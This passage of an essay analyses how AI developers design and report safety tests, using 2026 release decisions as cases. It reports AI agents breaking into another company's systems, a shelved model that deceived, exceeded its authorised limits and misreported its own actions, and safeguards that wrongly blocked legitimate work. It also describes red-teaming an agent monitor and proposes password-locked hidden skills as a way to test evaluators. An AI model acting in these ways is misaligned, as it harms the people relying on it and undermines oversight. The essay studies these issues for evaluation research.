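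In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It orders agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. When the administration finalised its cybersecurity tests in August, an official did not immediately say what they would measure or how the results would be reported, as Rozen (2026) wrote in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

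A secret benchmark is harder for developers to prepare for, but outsiders cannot judge its error rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. The administration also asked American developers not to show unreleased models to the British institute. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the administration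 had dropped that request.

In September 2026, the heads of the main American developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and create board committees to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

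Some evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In March 2026, one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The chief executives of both developers have since promised more access of this kind.

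Both visits concerned monitoring and the behaviour of AI agents, so neither tested dangerous capabilities in the sense used here. But evaluators with an employee's access could see which tests a developer considered and then dropped, information that no published report includes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the government has also evaluated models. But the government no longer publishes its reports, so the claim is nearly right for anyone who has to rely on public evidence.

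### The record against the predictions

The threshold model predicts that developers of safe-looking models will avoid tests that could block deployment. Hong and colleagues' trial fits this prediction in one respect, because it used models that were already on the market, so it could not have delayed their release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. But a clear positive result would have embarrassed the companies and strengthened the case for restricting later models, so a developer that cared only about permission to deploy would have had no reason to support the trial.

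The voluntary government tests are harder to reconcile with the model. American developers gave access to unreleased AI systems to officials who had no power to stop a release. If developers accepted tests only to get permission to release, and testing took any money or effort, they would have refused. They may have wanted free help with security, a better reputation or a way to prevent stricter laws, and they may also have cared about the danger. Because the results are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how strong the tests were.

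The weaknesses that companies fixed after government tests suggest that the model also omits the option to fix problems. It assumes that a flag ends in refusal, but often the developer can add safeguards and deploy anyway. The easier the problems are to fix, the less reason a developer has to avoid a strong test. For example, if adding safeguards reduces the gain from deployment by a tenth, a perfect test at a prior of 0.05 lowers the developer's expected payoff from 1 to 0.995, instead of to 0.95. The developer would still slightly prefer no test, but a small benefit from finding problems early would make it prefer the test.

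The second prediction is that testing becomes stronger as models look more dangerous. Anthropic builds more capable models than Cohere and has the highest-scoring framework, while Cohere has the lowest. This is weak support, because it covers only two companies and Anthropic's score may simply reflect a larger safety staff. We can't use the frameworks to check the prediction that clearances leave approvers only just willing to deploy, because none defines its risk tolerance well enough to give a value for t.

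### Other reasons for weak tests

Strong tests can be expensive. Hong and colleagues' participants spent roughly 22,600 paid hours in the laboratory, and staff and materials added to the cost. Cost could easily explain why developers rarely run such trials, but it is a poor reason to limit a model to a few attempts at an automated task, since more attempts may require only more computing time.

Time pressure could limit testing as much as money does. The trial lasted eight weeks, twice the access period that the EU Code recommends, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was under way. A developer could start earlier with an unfinished version of its model, but that version might be less capable than the one it releases. Even a company that wants to know the result can face strong competitive pressure to skip a long test.

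Evaluators also lack established methods. A notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), appeared only in November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Even careful researchers can end up with a weaker test than they planned. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% of Hong and colleagues' control group and 27% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did.

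A lack of known methods does not explain all the low scores in the framework review. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which fits the idea that nobody yet knows how to do it well. The same company would score 75% on governance, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and AI companies could copy those arrangements. Yet the median governance score was 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

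A weak test may be the right choice for society when a model is unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose that holding back a harmless model costs society $500 million, and deploying a dangerous one is nine times as bad. If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 0.05, a perfect test is worth up to $225 million. If it is 0.001, a perfect test is worth only $4.5 million, and a large laboratory trial with a substantial miss rate might not be worth running. But this depends on how bad the harm would be. If deploying a dangerous model is 99 times as bad (t = 0.01), a perfect test is worth about $50 million even at a prior of 0.001.

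Each explanation predicts a different pattern, though several could be true of the same company.

| Explanation | What developers would do | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Adopt cheap improvements to tests and reject expensive ones | The price of each improvement they considered |
| Haste | Test less when a rival is about to release, and continue testing after their own release | Dates of tests and of rivals' releases |
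| Lack of method | Make similar mistakes whether or not they would welcome a high score, and improve when better guidance appears | Test designs before and after new guidance |
| Low prior | Test little when danger is very unlikely, and most when the deployment decision is close | Internal forecasts written before testing |
| Desire for permission | Test little when the decision is close, reject even cheap improvements that could produce a flag, and recheck flags more than clearances | Full logs, including repeated and abandoned tests |

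Without running new experiments, researchers could compare how strongly developers test the same models for dangerous capabilities and on the mathematics or programming benchmarks that they hope will impress customers. If a developer gives its model many attempts, a large computing budget and the best available tools on those benchmarks, but much less on similar automated tests for danger, neither cost nor lack of method is a good explanation for the difference. The developer might still have tested less because it thought the model was unlikely to be dangerous, so the comparison would be most informative for models that the developer itself had described as close to a capability threshold.

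Evaluators could also measure miss rates. They could train models to perform a harmless but difficult task, teach them to hide the skill unless the user gives a password, and ask a developer's testing team to look for it without saying which models have it. The share of these models that the team cleared would estimate its miss rate for hidden skills of that kind. If the team missed many of them despite trying hard, weak methods would be the more likely explanation. If the same team found them easily but used less thorough procedures before real releases, the explanation would have to be cost, haste, a low prior probability of dangerous capabilities, or the developer's wish for permission to release the model.

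## Release decisions and public claims as case evidence

Developers explain their biggest release decisions in some detail. Readers can use those explanations to work out roughly how dangerous a developer thought its model was before testing, how much suspicion it would tolerate and still release the model, which test it ran and what it stood to gain. The first two estimates are partly guesswork.

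### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3. The company's policy required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Under this rule, doubt about a model's capabilities counts against releasing it without the stronger protections, which implies a fairly low deployment threshold.

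The prior probability that Claude Opus 4 had dangerous capabilities was well above zero. Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had warned that near-future models might need more protection. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day of the release, cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators had found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons.

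By adopting ASL-3 protections, Anthropic could release the model without waiting for a conclusive test. In return, it accepted a "moderate" increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, and it put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Part of this work was already done, because Anthropic began preparing the protections before it had a model that required them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

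OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* classifies it as High capability in biology and chemistry, which means that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. An OpenAI employee nevertheless said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

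Test scores alone do not seem to explain why OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk. It was the first OpenAI model to be classified that way, according to a comment by OpenAI's Boaz Barak quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, yet the outside review *ChatGPT Agent* found that it performed much like earlier models such as o3. OpenAI may have become stricter or finished building the safeguards. It may also have thought that the new tools made the same knowledge more useful to an attacker, since the agent's system card lists terminal access and a broader range of users as new risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats the precautionary wording almost unchanged for the next major model.

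Neither decision matches the basic threshold model, which predicts that a developer facing a sceptical approver will run a test just strong enough to earn a clearance. Both companies released their models without one. An innocent explanation that fits well is that finding out whether a model is dangerous can take longer than adding safeguards. For instance, Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial could not settle much the same question about novices. A less flattering explanation is that leaving the question open harms a company less than confirming the danger would.

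Caution can also earn a developer praise. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called OpenAI's classification a "significant step". NTI works on nuclear and biological threats, so its approval is useful to a company that expects regulation.

### How safeguards weaken the motive to blur a test

OpenAI's framework lets it deploy a model rated High once it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Crossing the threshold therefore makes release more expensive but doesn't prevent it, which changes the developer's incentives. The following results come from the threshold model and use illustrative numbers.

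Suppose a flag requires the developer to add safeguards, which reduce its gain from deployment from 1 to 1 − c. Let t = 0.1 be the highest posterior at which the approver permits an unrestricted release. At a prior of 0.4, the developer still does best with the lenient Test A, but it gains much less by choosing it over a perfect test.

| Cost of a flag to the developer | Payoff with no test | With full revelation | With Test A | Gain from blurring |
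|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (release refused) | 0 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.067 |
| 20% of the gain from deployment | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.933 | 0.013 |
| 5% of the gain from deployment | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.003 |

The gain from blurring the test is c(1 − μ0)t/(1 − t), which is proportional to c, the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards cost 5% of the gain from deployment, a reputation for rigour worth a third of one per cent of that gain would be enough to make the developer prefer the perfect test.

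When safeguards reduce the developer's payoff only slightly, they also remove most of the reason to run a misleading test, and with it much of the reason to run a good one. In the last row, Test A raises the developer's payoff by only 0.033 compared with applying the safeguards without testing. A developer would skip any test that reduced its payoff by more than that, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did.

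Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Further testing on that question could have made a difference only if it showed that the model was below the threshold.

Real safeguards have blocked legitimate work. Rob Patro, a computer scientist who maintains a widely used genomics program, asked Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The model's safeguards immediately blocked the request and offered to send it to an older model (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Each such reduction lowers c and so weakens the developer's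 reason to avoid a flag.

An approver now has to judge how well the safeguards work. Suppose again that deploying a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one. If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the loss from deploying a dangerous model falls from 9 to 0.9, and the approver will permit a release with safeguards as long as the posterior probability that the model is dangerous is no higher than 0.53. If they prevent only half the harm, the limit is 0.18. At a posterior of 0.4, the approver will therefore permit the release if they believe the first estimate and refuse it if they believe the second.

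The developer usually chooses the tests of its safeguards too, so its motive to be vague may shift from capability tests to safeguard tests. Anthropic's announcement said early testing suggested it could "substantially" reduce the success of jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's protections, but gave no rate. *ChatGPT Agent* objects that OpenAI's security standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

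OpenAI has since gone further and released GPT-6 Astra, which met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the company limited Astra to defensive tasks at launch and blocked it from creating exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. In the simple model, an approver who was certain that an AI system was dangerous would never permit its release, because holding it back has no downside. OpenAI evidently also considers the benefits people would lose if it held back a capable system.

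### A clearance without a number

The motive to blur should be stronger at a threshold where safeguards are unproven or very expensive. CB-2 may be an example. A model reaches it if it can replace leading specialists in novel weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it.

It was uncertain beforehand whether the new model would reach CB-2. Mythos 5.1 had fallen short two months earlier, and Mowshowitz describes the new model as moderately more capable. The threshold is defined only in words, and Anthropic had recently changed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its safety policy. Revising a definition is reasonable as knowledge improves, but a company that writes the threshold, designs the test and judges the result has discretion at every stage.

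Much of the evidence came from an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involving rare earths. The results pointed in different directions:

- No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
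- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 respectively said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Anthropic also found persistent failures of judgement. For example, the model cited research with only shallow relevance and overstated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The company gave these weaknesses more weight than the time saved. That may well be right, since a fast assistant with poor judgement doesn't replace a leading specialist. But without a published rule for combining the measures, an outsider can't tell whether the same results would have led to clearance regardless of what the developer wanted.

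Mowshowitz accepts the result but doubts the method. He says scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic decides each time that they are not high enough. At some point, he argues, a model will overcome the remaining weaknesses without any warning from the tests.

Repeated clearances can become less reassuring. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold if its predecessors have not, later models keep any capability gained, and the test misses half of all dangerous models. If the test's errors are independent from one model to the next, the probability that a cleared model is dangerous never rises much above 5%, however many models the developer releases.

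Now suppose the miss rate is 1/2 for a different reason, namely an even chance that the whole method is blind to the capability and an even chance that it never misses. After n clearances in a row, the posterior is

(1 − 0.95^n)/(1 + 0.95^n).

This is 0.026 after one clearance, 0.10 after four and 0.25 after ten. An approver with t = 0.1 should stop permitting deployment after the fourth clearance, even though every model has passed.

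Changing the method from time to time would reduce this problem. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic introduced no new automated test for CB-2 between May and that model's release in September. Its complaint about the lack of outside checks is stronger because Anthropic had given third parties a version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as autonomy.

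Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5.2. Before release, METR (2026) tested the model's ability to do AI research and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate that work. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision to clear the model on this threshold, citing METR's separate estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9-fold. That published figure gave him something definite to argue from, which he lacked in biology.

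The lack of a stated cut-off fits the prediction that a developer near a threshold will avoid a test that could bind it. The prediction is harder to square with the effort spent on expert exercises and the publication of results that make the model look more dangerous. An innocent explanation for the missing cut-off is that nobody may yet know how to reduce expert judgement to a number. Anthropic may also have had less to lose from a flag than the wording of its policy implies. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, which proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, reports that Anthropic had already introduced protective measures in response to both with Mythos 5.

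### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports, citing a statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions.

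These tests measured alignment, meaning how a model tends to behave, rather than dangerous capability. The threshold model still applies if μ is the probability that the AI model is unacceptably misaligned. But a bad alignment result has no advertising value, because hardly anyone wants a model that misleads its users, whereas some customers will pay for one that can find software flaws.

OpenAI had reason to be suspicious before the tests. It says that after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. But the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had looked better than the model before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as that earlier model in a simulation with more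 than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says the launch had been expected in October. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a successor. If the successor took the cancelled model's place, the launch was delayed by about two and a half to seven weeks. Like safeguards, a quick replacement reduces what a developer loses when a test flags a model, and makes a misleading test less attractive.

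The case contradicts the cynical view that a company's own tests never stop a release, but it is consistent with the threshold model, in which even a developer that cares only about permission to release has some of its models flagged. At a prior of 0.4, Test A flags a third of all models. High suspicion and a stricter standard should also lead to stronger tests, and OpenAI had both.

The fact that OpenAI was its own approver is harder to reconcile with the model. If OpenAI had wanted only to release, it could have waived the result. Concern for safety would explain why it did not, but so would ordinary quality control, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a poor product. Such an agent is also a hazard to the company itself, because staff use its models before customers do. A developer that expects to bear the damage itself has a selfish reason to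 want an accurate test, just as it does when it is liable for harm.

### Danger as publicity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to approved organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, including every major operating system and browser.

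With version 5.2, Anthropic also gave misuse as the reason for its two-tier releases. Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues describe Glasswing as a way to learn about risks before a wider release, as in their model of trial releases. They recall that when they first presented the model, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict a release for this purpose.

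Commentators disagree about whether the warnings were also meant as marketing, but the warnings could have worked that way. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cybersecurity models for vetted users, and tells business customers that the models they can buy are a step behind the ones the companies have. A customer who believes this will think more highly of all three companies. Coverage of Astra also reported its perfect score on a test of exploiting software flaws alongside the news that it had reached the Critical level.

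Safeguards make it much easier for publicity to change which test a developer prefers. If a flag blocks deployment, publicity has this effect only if it is worth more than deployment itself. If the developer can still sell a flagged model with safeguards that cost a share c of the gain from deployment, publicity only has to be worth more than that share. For example, if the safeguards cost 5% of the gain, publicity worth 6% is enough to make the developer prefer a flag to a clearance. Precautionary classification therefore reduces the motive to hide danger and can create a motive to exaggerate it.

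Anthropic did not have this option in April, however, because it was not yet selling a model of this class to the public with safeguards. It gave up two months of general sales before releasing Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos that barred Anthropic from serving non-US citizens, including its own employees. Patro reports that the company withdrew the models and restored access when the government lifted the controls a couple of weeks later. Whatever the government's reasons, a developer that advertises how dangerous its models are risks an outside approver acting on that claim.

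The claims were also unusually easy to check. The maker of a browser can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, so false reports would soon have become embarrassing. The Mythos Preview system card also describes expert sessions and trials in biology, even though Anthropic was not seeking permission for a public release. A developer that wanted only permission would have had little reason to publish such results, but one that wanted to impress investors or warn people would have had a reason.

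A warning can be both true and profitable, so proof that Anthropic benefited would not show that it invented the danger. False alarms are better evidence, because a developer that wants publicity has less reason to remove them from its claims. For Mythos, the relevant figure would be the share of claimed flaws that software makers confirmed as real and serious.

In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz thinks the concern about releasing it was reasonable at the time because nobody knew how such a model would be used. One false alarm is consistent with both honest caution and a wish for attention, so this case alone can't show why OpenAI withheld the model.

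### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

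Like the Glasswing announcement, the statement tells investors and customers that the companies' unreleased models can do something remarkable and dangerous, but it gives them far less evidence, with no scores or examples. A rational audience should discount such a claim if nothing else supports it. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That confirmation is stronger evidence than further detail from the companies would be, because the agency does not profit from making their models look capable.

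The statement being joint also weakens one marketing explanation, because neither company can use it to look more capable than the other, although both may look further ahead of everyone else. Announcing together may also have made disclosure easier. In Ding's model, laboratories stay silent because they fear losing ground to each other, and a joint announcement reduces that risk.

A developer that cares only about getting its models approved would have little reason to announce a danger in unreleased ones, since doing so invites approvers to be stricter. The announcement fits the advertising motive, but it fits normal practice in computer security equally well. People who find a flaw first tell those who can fix it, then publish a warning without the details an attacker would need. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027, a costly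 step that makes sense only if they believe the warning.

### Why cases reveal neither motives nor frequencies

Even an accurate account of what a developer did is weak evidence of its motive. At a prior of 0.4 and t = 0.1, a developer that wants only permission and runs Test A will hold back 33% of its models, while one that wants the truth and runs a perfect test will hold back 40%. Someone who starts with even odds between the two motives and sees one model held back should raise the probability that the developer wants the truth only from 0.50 to 0.55. On average, it would take about 300 independent decisions for the evidence to favour the developer's actual motive by 20 to 1.

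Details such as the number of attempts or the handling of false alarms could distinguish between the motives faster. But developers write most of the documents that contain those details, and do so after making the decision. A company can also have several motives at once. Its safety staff may want to know the truth while its sales staff want a launch date, and the final choice may satisfy both.

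Estimating how often developers behave in a certain way requires a list of all their decisions, including unpublicized ones. Suppose companies get 20 alarming test results in a year. They shelve the model in 4 cases, and in the other 16 they retrain or retest it and then release it. If the press reports all 4 shelved models but only 2 of the others, companies will have shelved the model in two thirds of the publicly known cases but only one fifth of all cases. If the press instead favored stories about ignored warnings, the public record would understate how often companies shelve models.

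The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Nobody outside the industry knows how many other models have failed a test without news coverage, or how many passed on a second attempt. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be unusual in how carefully they test or how much they explain, so their decisions are a poor guide to what companies that publish less do.
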